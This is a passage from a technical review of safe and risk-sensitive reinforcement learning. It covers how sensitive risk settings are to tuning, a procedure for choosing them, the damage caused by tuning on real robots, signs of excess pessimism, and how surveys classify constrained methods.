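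At η = 0.1, the noise can therefore hide the switch. With κ = 0.2, the short route's value should settle at 5.6, just below the long route's 6. But two good trips in a row raise it from 5.6 to 6.3, and the robot then takes the short route until the next accident. A sweep at this step size would show a gradual change in damage around κ = 0.152 instead of the predicted jump.

Convergence proofs avoid the problem by shrinking the step size. They usually assume, as Goodall and Belardinelli do, that the step sizes add up to infinity and their squares add up to a finite number. A step size of 1/n on the nth visit meets both conditions and makes the estimate a plain average, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 after 1,000 trips. But the learner then reacts slowly if the accident rate changes later.

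Estimates of the tail are noisy for a similar reason. At α = 0.5, the short route's CVaR is 4, so the robot should avoid it. But after 100 trips, there is a 26% chance that the robot has had three accidents or fewer. It then estimates the CVaR to be at least 6.4 and still prefers the short route.

The discount factor of a risk critic can make a risk limit meaningless. At a discount factor of 0.8, a certain accident 14 steps away counts as a risk of 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%, so it falls within a 5% limit, as does any certain accident further away. At 0.99, the accident would have to be about 300 steps away to fall within the same limit.

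Goodall and Belardinelli avoid the problem by counting every violation equally, however late it comes. Their critic instead covers a fixed number of future steps, which is another hyperparameter. They suggest raising this number until the learner reaches the desired level of safety. Once it is high enough, raising it further only adds computation.

Even ideal settings of κ, θ or α may not help when accidents are rare, because without any accidents in the data, every setting leads to the same choice as a risk-neutral learner's. If an accident happens on average once in 1,000 trials, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 trials contain none. It takes about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

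### Measuring sensitivity

The simplest test is a sensitivity curve, which plots performance against one setting. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats a nearly flat curve over a wide range as a sign that the method is insensitive to that setting. A large change within a narrow range suggests the method will be hard to deploy. The curve can miss the best performance if the tested values are poorly chosen.

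Risk-sensitive methods need a plot of the damage rate against κ as well as the mean return, because the return alone can make κ seem unimportant. In the two-route example, as κ passes its switching point, the mean return falls by 14%, from 7 to 6, while the damage rate falls from 5% to zero.

Curves also become impractical with many settings and several environments. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a single measure:

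sensitivity = average of the best scores in each environment − best average score of any single setting

The first term allows separate tuning for each environment, while the second uses the same setting everywhere. Because rewards differ greatly between tasks, the scores in each environment are rescaled so that the 5th percentile of all results becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1.

Suppose a designer tolerates an accident rate of up to 3% and has two environments. In the original, the accident rate on the short route is 5%, so the robot should take the long route. In the second, the rewards are ten times as large and the rate is 2%, so it should take the short one. The right route scores 1 and the wrong one 0. When tuned separately for each environment, every method averages 1. A single κ of 0.3 also gets both right, so the sensitivity to κ is 0. But k would have to be above 0.0058 in the first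 environment and below 0.0040 in the second, so the best average with a single value is 0.5, and the sensitivity to k is 0.5. The result for θ is the same.

Adkins and colleagues applied their measure to PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, and to several versions that normalise its inputs, value targets or learning signal. They tested hundreds of hyperparameter settings on simulated robot tasks, using over 4.3 million training runs and 13 trillion steps. The versions that improved PPO's best performance also made it more sensitive to hyperparameters, although many practitioners expect normalisation to make tuning easier. The other versions had little effect on performance or sensitivity. Adkins and colleagues suggest that some apparent improvements in algorithms may come from a greater reliance on tuning.

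The score is the average return during training, so it reflects damage only if damage lowers the return. A designer can calculate the same measure for damage, but without rescaling by percentiles, because a tolerable accident rate is an absolute number.

One of the normalisations they tested could be dangerous for a learner that has to avoid rare disasters. It replaces each value target x with sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), which compresses large numbers. Suppose an accident on the short route gives a return of −500 instead of −50, which makes the true mean return −15.5. A learner that averages the compressed returns and then converts the result back gets 6.15, so the robot takes the short route. Such compression can cancel out the caution that a risk setting is supposed to add.

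### Sensitivity to the risk setting

The ablations by McCarthy and colleagues show that damage can change a lot while the reward stays almost the same. ORAC, their optimistic explorer, has separate settings for optimism about reward and about cost. They varied each setting on the harder of their two robot navigation tasks, with α = 0.5 and a limit of 10 on the CVaR of the cost.

| Setting | Value | Reward | CVaR of the cost |
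|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism about cost | 0.5 | 14.0 | 14.3 |
| | 1 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| | 1.5 | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| Optimism about reward | 2 | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| | 4 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| | 5 | 14.0 | 13.5 |

The reward varied by only 3%, but the CVaR of the cost varied by almost half. Only the combination from the main experiments, 1 and 4, stayed within the limit. This evidence is fairly weak because the other values had four training runs each, compared with ten for the main combination, and the CVaR varied by 1.5 to 6.7 between runs.

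Halving α from 0.5 to 0.25 reduced ORAC's reward by 4% on the easier task and 19% on the harder one. For WCSAC, which ORAC extends, the reductions were 5% and 29%. The same increase in caution therefore reduced reward several times more on the harder task.

The way a method calculates CVaR can matter more than α. McCarthy and colleagues compared two versions of WCSAC over five runs, both with α = 0.5 and a cost limit of 10. The original version averages sampled quantiles, while the other uses a learned threshold so it can compute CVaR as an ordinary average. On the easier task, the CVaR of the cost was 14.3 with the original and 9.0 with the threshold. On the harder task, it was 25.8 and 13.0, respectively. A designer who changes the implementation should repeat the sweep.

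### Ordinary sensitivity

Deep reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings with or without risk management, and Sauer's master's thesis covers both cases. It compares constrained methods, which train the policy to stay within a cost limit, with shields, which correct or block the policy's actions. CPO and PPOLag are constrained methods. SEditor uses a second policy to edit the first one's actions, and plain PPO does not account for safety. Each episode ended at the first violation with a cost of 1, so the average cost is the probability of a crash.

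Sauer first kept the cost limit fixed and tuned only the learning rates and discount factors of all four algorithms on seven simulated navigation and driving tasks. Sauer ran each candidate setting with three seeds (random starting points for training). On a task where a vehicle must drive around an obstacle, small changes to these settings decided whether CPO and SEditor consistently reached the goal or consistently crashed. The best discount factor for CPO's cost estimates ranged from 0.909 to 0.994 across the tasks. A violation 30 steps away counts for about 6% of its full cost at the first value and 84% at the second.

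The search was limited. SEditor had only about 15 trials on each of the four navigation tasks. The five tuned hyperparameters for PPOLag are identical to five decimal places on three tasks, probably because each search began with the same random candidates and no later candidate did better.

Sauer then varied the cost limit on one navigation task, using five new seeds and keeping the other settings at the values tuned for a limit of 0.394. CPO and SEditor both stayed within a limit of 0.25, and CPO also stayed within 0.1, but neither solved the task within 0.01. CPO's return fell as the limit became stricter, while SEditor's remained steady. Changing the limit had no visible effect on PPOLag, which crashed in about half its episodes, at least as often as PPO.

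Sauer did not retune the other settings for the stricter limits, so unsuitable learning rates may have caused some of the failures. A designer can separate the effects of the risk setting and the learning rate by testing combinations of the two in a grid. If damage varies as much between learning rates at one risk setting as it does between risk settings, the sweep provides little evidence about the effect of the risk setting. Including the risk-neutral setting in the grid shows how much of the variation is unrelated to caution.

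Sauer found no clear winner between constrained methods and shields. SEditor earned 20 to 30% more reward than the other algorithms on most of the navigation tasks, while CPO had the fewest crashes during training on all four tasks. The algorithms came from different software packages and had networks of different sizes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shield.

### A tuning procedure

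These results suggest the following procedure for choosing a risk setting.

1. Divide all rewards by one fixed number, such as the return of a typical good episode. Then k and θ have a similar meaning across tasks. Normalisation that adapts during training is less suitable, because it changes the effective θ as the learner improves. It can have other side effects too. Sauer suspects that SEditor's reward normalisation contributed to its habit of stopping near the goal instead of reaching it.

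2. Write down the highest tolerable damage rate and the period it covers, for example one damaged robot per 1,000 trips. For methods without an explicit limit, this is the standard for judging the sweep.

3. Sweep the setting in simulation on a logarithmic scale, starting from the risk-neutral value. For α, this could be 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01. For κ, the useful scale is the factor (1 + κ)/(1 − κ) by which it multiplies the odds of damage. Factors of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 correspond to κ = 0, 0.5, 0.82, 0.94 and 0.98. An evenly spaced sweep from 0 to 0.75 would only reach a factor of 7. If damage is still above the tolerable rate at the cautious end, extend the sweep.

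4. Train with many seeds, and use new ones for the final test. If a setting fails in 30% of training runs, three seeds will all succeed 34% of the time, and ten will all succeed 3% of the time. Reporting only the best run is misleading. In Sauer's car race, PPOLag averaged about 31,000 crashes during training, with a standard deviation of 20,000 between seeds. The policy from its best seed was safe, but it drove away from both the obstacle and the goal.

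5. Report the return and the damage for every setting in the sweep, along with the number of test trials. If 3,000 trials contain no accident, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. Telling a rate of one in 1,000 from two in 1,000 takes about 23,500 trials per setting. It also helps to report several parts of the return distribution. Moghimi and Ku tested policies trained for α = 0.2 on 10,000 simulated trading episodes and plotted the CVaR at levels from 0.1 to 1. Two methods were about equally good at 0.2, but one had a clearly higher mean.

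6. Repeat the test with higher and lower accident rates, both with the trained policy and after retraining. Lower rates can cause trouble too. When McCarthy and colleagues made the guard in their maze rarer, WCSAC learned the safe path in three runs out of ten instead of six. This is only a hint, because two sets of ten runs with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes about 26% of the time.

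The score used to select settings matters as much as the settings themselves. In Sauer's obstacle task, the vehicle lost points at every step according to its distance from the goal, so an early crash could earn a higher return than a slow, safe trip. PPO and PPOLag learned to drive straight into the obstacle. Sauer tuned PPO on return alone, and its scores looked good despite the crashes. Sauer tuned the other methods on a score that equals the return when the crash rate is within the limit and gets worse in proportion to any excess.

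### Settings that change during training

Some designers change a setting gradually during training. Whether this is safe depends on whether the setting affects only exploration or also the final choice.

Settings that only affect exploration can shrink to zero. McCarthy and colleagues reduce the maximum size of ORAC's optimistic shift linearly from 4 to 0, so the agent ends up following the cautious policy. The controllability weight w also steers exploration, and Gehring and Precup suggested reducing it over time, but in the two-route example it is the only thing that keeps the robot off the short route. If w falls linearly from 0.5 to 0 over 10,000 trips, it passes the switching point after about 6,500. The robot then takes the short route for the remaining 3,500 trips, has about 175 accidents, and ends with the risk-neutral policy.

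Settings that define the objective have to end at their intended value, but they can start milder, as α does in CeSoR, which addresses blindness to success. But if α falls linearly from 1 to 0.1 over 8,000 trips, a robot with accurate estimates takes the short route until α reaches 0.75. It has about 110 accidents over those roughly 2,200 trips, so this schedule is better suited to a simulator than to a real machine.

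### Damage from tuning on real equipment

Tuning on real equipment itself causes damage, because a sweep has to include settings that turn out to be too risky. Suppose the designer tests six values of κ on real robots, three on each side of the switching point, with ten training runs of 1,000 trips for each value. At the training rates from the first example, the risky settings cause 47.5 accidents per run and the safe ones 2.5. The whole sweep causes 1,500 accidents, as many as a robot that always took the short route would have in 30,000 trips.

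Sauer's crash counts suggest that tuning a deep reinforcement learning agent could cause many more crashes than one final training run. On the simulated navigation task with the varied cost limit, a single training run of 10 million steps caused about 3,000 crashes with CPO and 4,700 with SEditor. Each tuning trial trained three agents for up to 2.5 million steps. If crashes were as frequent in tuning as in the final runs and no trial stopped early, 15 trials with SEditor would have caused about 50,000 crashes.

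Learning a model of the environment can reduce the number of violations during training. SPICE, a shield that uses such a model, had 47 in the car race, compared with about 1,400 for CPO. But SPICE only learned to keep its distance from the obstacle, and training was too slow for Sauer to tune it.

If some tuning on the real machine is unavoidable, the designer should start with the most cautious setting that worked in simulation and relax it in small steps. In the two-route example, the robot then stays on the long route, apart from any random exploration, until the setting passes the switching point. The designer can see the change of route immediately and go back to the previous setting. The first accident on the short route comes on the twentieth trip on average, so the designer has a good chance of catching the change before an accident happens.

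## Checking for excess pessimism and distorted values, and what surveys report

A setting that looks good in a sweep can still leave the designer with a robot that does too little, or with values that nobody can interpret. García and Fernández raise three objections to methods that build caution into the action values:

- If the update is conservative, the policy may be overly pessimistic.
- The worst outcome may have high utility in the long run but fatal consequences in the short run.
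- The true long-term utility of the actions is lost.

They raise these objections against Mihatsch and Neuneier's weighted errors and Geibel and Wysotzki's weighted sum of return and risk. They state the objections in a few lines and cite no experiment there to support them.

### The price of caution

Every cautious policy gives up some average return, so a low return alone does not show that a policy is too pessimistic. A better measure is the price of each accident it prevents:

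price = average return given up per trip / accidents prevented per trip

A robot that switches from the short route to the long one gives up 1 point of average return per trip and prevents 0.05 accidents, so it gives up 20 points per accident prevented. The average return already includes the damage from accidents, so these 20 points are in addition to that damage. A robot that leaves the rare-disaster route also loses 1 point per trip but prevents only 0.001 accidents, so it gives up 1,000 points per accident prevented.

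A designer who would give up 20 points to avoid a risk, but not 1,000, could use weighted errors at κ = 0.5, which make the agent avoid the short route but take the rare-disaster route. Exponential utility at θ = 0.1 makes it avoid both, which is too pessimistic for this designer. Another designer may find that setting correct if the disaster could kill someone.

Gaskett's minimax learner, which never reached its goal, is the clearest experimental support for the first objection. García and Fernández also describe a portfolio experiment published by Castro and colleagues in 2012. It tested several criteria, including the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. The policy trained with the Sharpe ratio almost never bought the asset that carried a risk of default.

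The two routes suggest why. The short route has a ratio of 7/√171, or about 0.54. A route that always returns 0.01 has no spread, so its ratio is infinite and the robot would prefer it. But both experiments used extreme criteria, so they do not show that a mild κ or θ would be too pessimistic.

### Harm followed by reward

The second objection applies when the episode continues after the damage, but not when the learner has destroyed itself and so has no long run. Suppose a robot can choose between two jobs. The first carries a 1% chance of injuring someone at the start, which loses the robot 50 points, and then earns it 100 points whether or not anyone was hurt. The second always earns 40.

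The worst possible return from the first job is 50, so minimax Q-learning and CVaR at any α both choose it. A more pessimistic update does not help, because the later reward outweighs the injury in every case.

The objection is right about this example, but it applies equally to ordinary Q-learning. It does not apply to Geibel and Wysotzki's method if the designer sets a limit on risk. Their risk critic gives the first job a risk of 1% however much it earns later, so a limit of 0.1% rules it out. If the designer uses a fixed penalty instead, the later reward affects the choice again. If the reward leaves out the 50-point loss, the penalty has to exceed 6,000 points before the robot turns the job down.

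Later in the survey, García and Fernández use almost the same words to argue that a learner should react to danger from its first steps. But the survey's table of drawbacks lists the same complaint for risk-directed exploration, which does not change the values, so the complaint is not specific to methods that alter them.

### When the ordinary value matters

The third objection is correct as a description. At κ = 0.5, weighted errors give the short route a value of 1.8, the same as a route that always returns 1.8, so nobody can recover the short route's mean return of 7 from that value.

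This does no harm while the robot uses the values only to pick a route, but it becomes a problem when someone reuses them, for instance to start training a less cautious robot. Values learned at different settings of κ are not comparable either, since the same route is worth 5.6 at κ = 0.2. An auditor who sees a prediction of 1.8 next to an average return of 7 also cannot tell deliberate caution from a software fault.

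The remedy is to train a second, risk-neutral estimate on the same experience:

Q_N(s, a) ← Q_N(s, a) + η[r + γQ_N(s′, a′) − Q_N(s, a)]

Here a′ is the action that the cautious policy prefers in s′. The robot still acts on the risk-sensitive values, while Q_N estimates the cautious policy's average return. Replacing Q_N(s′, a′) with the maximum over next actions gives an estimate of a risk-neutral policy's average return instead. The difference between the two estimates at the start of an episode is the average return lost by being cautious. If the values are stored in tables, each extra estimate needs as much memory as the original.

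Some methods keep an ordinary estimate of expected return. Geibel and Wysotzki's learner stores return and risk separately, and a quantile learner can average its quantiles to get the mean. Gehring and Precup kept their controllability score separate from the values to preserve this estimate. García and Fernández suggest also separating Geibel and Wysotzki's risk function from the values and using it only to guide exploration. A designer could then compare the effect of risk in the objective with its effect on exploration alone.

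The altered value of 1.8 can be defended as correct under a different criterion. It is the certain payment that someone who gives bad surprises three times the weight of good ones would consider as good as the short route. This defense is sound if the designer chose that criterion deliberately.

It is weaker when the value reflects something the designer never intended. In the corridor example, the β-pessimistic value fell from 10 to −6.3 over three steps because the update kept including a step off the edge that the learner would never take. Stepwise CVaR gave ten trips a value of −500, as if every trip would end in damage.

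### How pessimism locks itself in

After its first accident on the short route, a greedy minimax learner lowers that route's value to −50, far below the long route's 6, and the robot never takes the short route again. The chance of an accident within the first ten tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The estimate stays at −50 because the robot collects no more experience on the short route, and more experience could not raise a minimax value anyway. This estimate is correct for a designer who cares only about the worst outcome, as long as the danger remains. But if someone repairs the floor that caused the accidents, every trip on the route gives a reward of 10, and the estimate will still be −50.

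With milder updates, the value estimate can recover after an accident, but only if the robot keeps trying the route. At κ = 0.1, the short route's value should settle at 6.4, which makes it the right choice. With a step size of 0.1, one accident drops the estimate from 6.4 to 0.2, and ten good trips bring it back above 6. A greedy robot never makes those trips, but one that explores with ε = 0.1 takes the short route on one trip in twenty. It therefore needs about 200 trips to try the short route ten times, and there is a 40% chance that at least one of those ten ends in an accident.

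Overestimates tend to correct themselves. A robot that overrates the short route takes it, has accidents and lowers its estimate. Excessive caution therefore lasts longer than overconfidence, which does more damage while it lasts.

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that when a method blocks actions, the agent may become too conservative because it never experiences parts of its environment. They add that overly strict safety can trap the agent in a policy that is only locally optimal.

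Adding a second, risk-neutral estimate does not correct the pessimism that keeps an agent off a route, because both estimates lack data from further trips. If the first trip on the short route ends in damage, a neutral estimate that starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1 drops to −5 and stays there because the agent does not take that route again.

A deliberate retest does help. If the robot makes 59 trips on the short route without an accident, the designer can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below 5%. Stopping at the first accident limits the damage to one robot. With minimax Q-learning, the designer also has to reset the value by hand after a successful test.

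### Signs of excess caution

Five signs suggest that a policy is too cautious or its values are misleading. The designer should check for them with exploration switched off and compare the results with those from a milder setting.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Idling | Every useful action looks too risky | Relax the limit, or supply better prior data |
| Timeouts | Caution builds up over a long task | Lower κ or β, or measure risk over the whole return |
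| Low coverage of states | The learner gave up on a region early | Start with a mild setting, or explore optimistically in a simulator |
| Damage no lower than with a milder setting | The measure misses the real danger, or the estimates are poor | Return to the milder setting and change the measure or the data |
| Predicted and realised returns differ | Deliberate caution, or a faulty estimate | Compare the realised return with a risk-neutral estimate |

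Idling may be a sign of excess pessimism when a less cautious policy makes progress without damage, though a drone may be right to wait for a gust to pass. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) calls staying in the current position for safety "extremely conservative". Staying in place may also be unsafe, since Mitta and colleagues' learner stayed beside an unsafe cell until it slipped in. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), the practical solution when no action meets the safety requirement is to lower the requirement where possible.

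Timeouts can make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose one policy has an accident in 1% of episodes and finishes its task in 20%, while another has accidents in 3% and finishes in 90%. The first has 5 accidents per 100 completed tasks and the second has 3.3, so the first will have more accidents if the robot has to repeat each task until it succeeds.

Low coverage needs a similar adjustment, because a cautious policy should avoid dangerous states. The useful figure is the share of states that the milder policy visited without later damage but the cautious policy never reached. This figure may be misleading if the milder policy was lucky, so the designer should use many episodes.

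A stricter setting is not worth using if it lowers reward without preventing any damage. Mitta and colleagues' learner without prior information became less safe under a stricter limit and needed better prior data. Changes in κ hardly affected the feed-tank controller, which needed a different measure of risk.

A gap between predicted and realised returns is easiest to interpret when outcomes are deterministic. In the corridor, the β-pessimistic learner predicts −6.3, but a robot that walks forward gets 10 every time, so the gap of 16.3 comes entirely from the update. Where outcomes vary, the designer can compare the risk-neutral prediction with the average realised return. If they agree, a gap between the risk-sensitive value and that average probably reflects the caution the designer intended; otherwise, the estimates need more data or a smaller step size.

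A policy can pass most of these checks and still be too cautious. A robot that always takes the long route never idles, finishes every trip, causes no damage and earns exactly the 6 points it predicts. The only possible sign of excess caution is that it never takes the short route, and avoiding that route is right if it is too dangerous. To find out whether it is, the designer has to estimate how many points the robot gives up per accident prevented, which requires some experience of the short route.

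### The 2015 taxonomy and its drawbacks

García and Fernández's survey sorts safe reinforcement learning into two branches. The first changes what the learner optimises, using worst-case criteria, risk-sensitive criteria, constraints, or other criteria, including value at risk. The second changes how the learner explores, using either outside knowledge or a measure of risk. Outside knowledge can be initial training data, demonstrations or advice from a teacher.

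Minimax and β-pessimistic Q-learning fall under worst-case criteria. Exponential utility, weighted errors, and Geibel and Wysotzki's method count as risk-sensitive. Gehring and Precup's controllability method counts as risk-directed exploration.

The survey's table of drawbacks lists pessimism and the loss of true long-term utility for both worst-case and risk-sensitive criteria. For constraints, it lists that many of the problems are computationally intractable, that the designer has to choose the right threshold, and that limits on the return or its variance do not suit every task. The survey lists the ease of switching between risk-averse and risk-seeking behaviour as an advantage of risk-sensitive criteria, but does not discuss how hard it is to find the right setting for that switch.

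These verdicts combine results from individual papers with the judgement of García and Fernández. Gaskett's experiment supports the claim that minimax learning is too pessimistic, and Geibel and Wysotzki's grid experiment supports the claim that variance can miss danger. But the methods were never compared on the same tasks. García and Fernández explain that a common benchmark is hard to design because the papers pursue different safety objectives and therefore produce different safe policies.

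Some of the evidence is also very limited. One early method for learning return distributions and acting on CVaR had proved effective only on a task with 14 states. In their survey, García and Fernández favour measuring risk by how well the learner knows its current state, which is the measure they used in their own method. Their recommendation may still be right, but it warrants some caution.

### What researchers tested up to 2022

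Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, used the 2015 taxonomy to count papers by approach. They searched six digital libraries for papers from January 2017 to August 2022, found 418, and kept 72 that proposed or extended a method and tested it. Constraints were the most common approach, with 18 papers.

The table shows the main approaches by field of experiment. A paper with experiments in several fields counts more than once.

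| Approach | Toy problems | Engineering | Economics | Computer science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Weighted sum of return and risk | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Risk-directed exploration | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Advice given by a teacher | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Exponential utility | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These counts measure popularity. They do not show that constraints prevented more damage than weighted sums, because the mapping did not compare results.

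Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found no papers on worst-case criteria, but this does not prove that researchers had abandoned the idea. They searched for papers containing "safe reinforcement learning" or "safe RL", or "reinforcement learning" together with a term for risk sensitivity or risk management. They could easily have missed worst-case work published under the name of robustness, which Kushwaha and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

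Of the 72 papers, 58 tested their method in only one field. Grid worlds appeared in 26 papers and robot control in 22.

The mapping also lists 178 risk factors, which are dangers or undesirable features in the experiments, such as a hole or a slippery floor. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues classified them by how likely the bad event is after an action that can cause it. They classed 112 as "guaranteed", such as a hole that the agent falls into whenever it steps there. Only four had a probability between 1% and 10%, and none was below 1%. They could not classify another 35 because the papers gave too little information or the task was too complex.

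By this classification, the short route's accidents are "rare", and the rare-disaster route falls into the class with no examples. Yet the values from different updates differ most for that route. This literature contains few direct tests for one-in-a-thousand accidents.

### What the reviews report about settings

Gu and colleagues write that the learning rate of RCPO, a constrained method from 2019, is hard to tune for real-world applications. Kushwaha and colleagues say the same of the penalty weight in constrained methods generally. They cite a remark by the developers of Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, that their baseline results showed a need for "stronger and/or better-tuned algorithms". That remark is evidence of poor results, which better tuning might or might not fix. Neither group gives a sensitivity curve like those discussed earlier, so Adkins and colleagues' measurements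 and Sauer's sweeps are better evidence of tuning difficulty.

Elsewhere the reviews discuss the choice of a limit. García and Fernández warn that a threshold can be too permissive or too restrictive. Gu and colleagues add that a cost limit of zero or below may lead to "lousy reward performance". Könighofer and colleagues describe how a shield's risk threshold makes it more or less restrictive, and suggest relaxing the threshold as the agent becomes more proficient. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues write more generally that the burden of deciding how to trade reward against risk falls on the designer.

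In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui compare seven ways of writing a constraint, each with a threshold. Four limit an average or a probability, and three require the agent to stay within the threshold with probability 1. They expect the stricter kind to be safer but usually to earn less reward. This expectation does not come from their own experiments, since they contribute proofs about how the formulations relate and a classification of existing algorithms.

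### Why attention moved to constraints

Kushwaha and colleagues call constraints the prevalent approach of recent years and give risk-sensitive methods only a short section. Könighofer and colleagues divide the field into methods that change the reward, methods that add a cost function and methods that block actions, with no separate category for risk-sensitive updates.

One reason is that a constraint separates safety from performance. The designer sets a limit, such as one accident per 1,000 trips, that means the same thing even if the rewards change. Some requirements are also constraints to begin with. García and Fernández mention a tax-collection system at New York State's Department of Taxation and Finance, whose learner had to stay within legal, business and resource limits.

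The mathematics is convenient too. If C is the total cost of an episode, the task is to maximise E[R] while keeping E[C] at or below d. Both are ordinary expected sums, so existing algorithms can estimate them, and several software libraries now include methods of this kind. A common approach gives the learner the reward r − pc, where c is the cost of the current step, and adjusts the penalty p during training:

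p ← p + step size × (measured average cost − d)

The penalty rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls, to a minimum of zero, while the policy stays within it. This resembles Geibel and Wysotzki's search. It answers the objection about lost utility if the learner estimates reward and cost separately, as Kushwaha and colleagues describe. If the learner uses a single estimate of r − pc, the values are altered as much as in any other penalty method.

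The designer no longer chooses p but still has to choose the step size for updating it. Suppose d = 0.02, the reward leaves out damage, p starts at 0, and the robot updates p after every 100 trips. The robot takes the short route until p passes 70. At a step size of 100, this takes 24 updates, during which the robot has about 120 accidents. At a step size of 1, it takes more than 2,300 updates, and the robot has about 11,700 accidents.

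Afterwards p moves up and down around 70, and the robot spends about 40% of its time on the short route. The average risk is then 0.02, but at any moment the policy's risk is either 0.05 or 0. If the designer stops training while the robot is on the short route, the final policy breaks the limit.

Algorithms designed to satisfy a safety constraint often have no guarantee of doing so. Wachi and colleagues list 18 algorithms that limit the expected total cost while learning from live experience. They credit six with a safety guarantee after training has converged, and only one of those six with a guarantee during training.

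The reviews differ even on CPO, one of the best-known algorithms. Kushwaha and colleagues say it nearly meets the limit after every update, while Wachi and colleagues list no guarantee. CPO's bound explains the disagreement, because it allows the cost to exceed the limit by the same kind of term as in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' proof. In that proof, the term came to about 1,400 times the largest average change in risk, so the bound keeps the cost near the limit only if that change is extremely small.

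Constraints can also be too pessimistic. Limiting the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is difficult, so some methods limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. Wachi and colleagues prove that this substitute is conservative. Suppose a tank leaves its permitted range in 1% of episodes and then stays outside for ten steps. The expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1, so the controller fails a limit of 0.05, even though it easily meets a 5% limit on the probability of leaving the range.

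The period that a limit covers also matters. If a task never ends and every trip carries the same risk, an accident is eventually certain, so any limit below 100% forbids the route, as the worst-case criterion would. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend setting the limit over a finite period, such as the length of a mission or the expected life of a battery.
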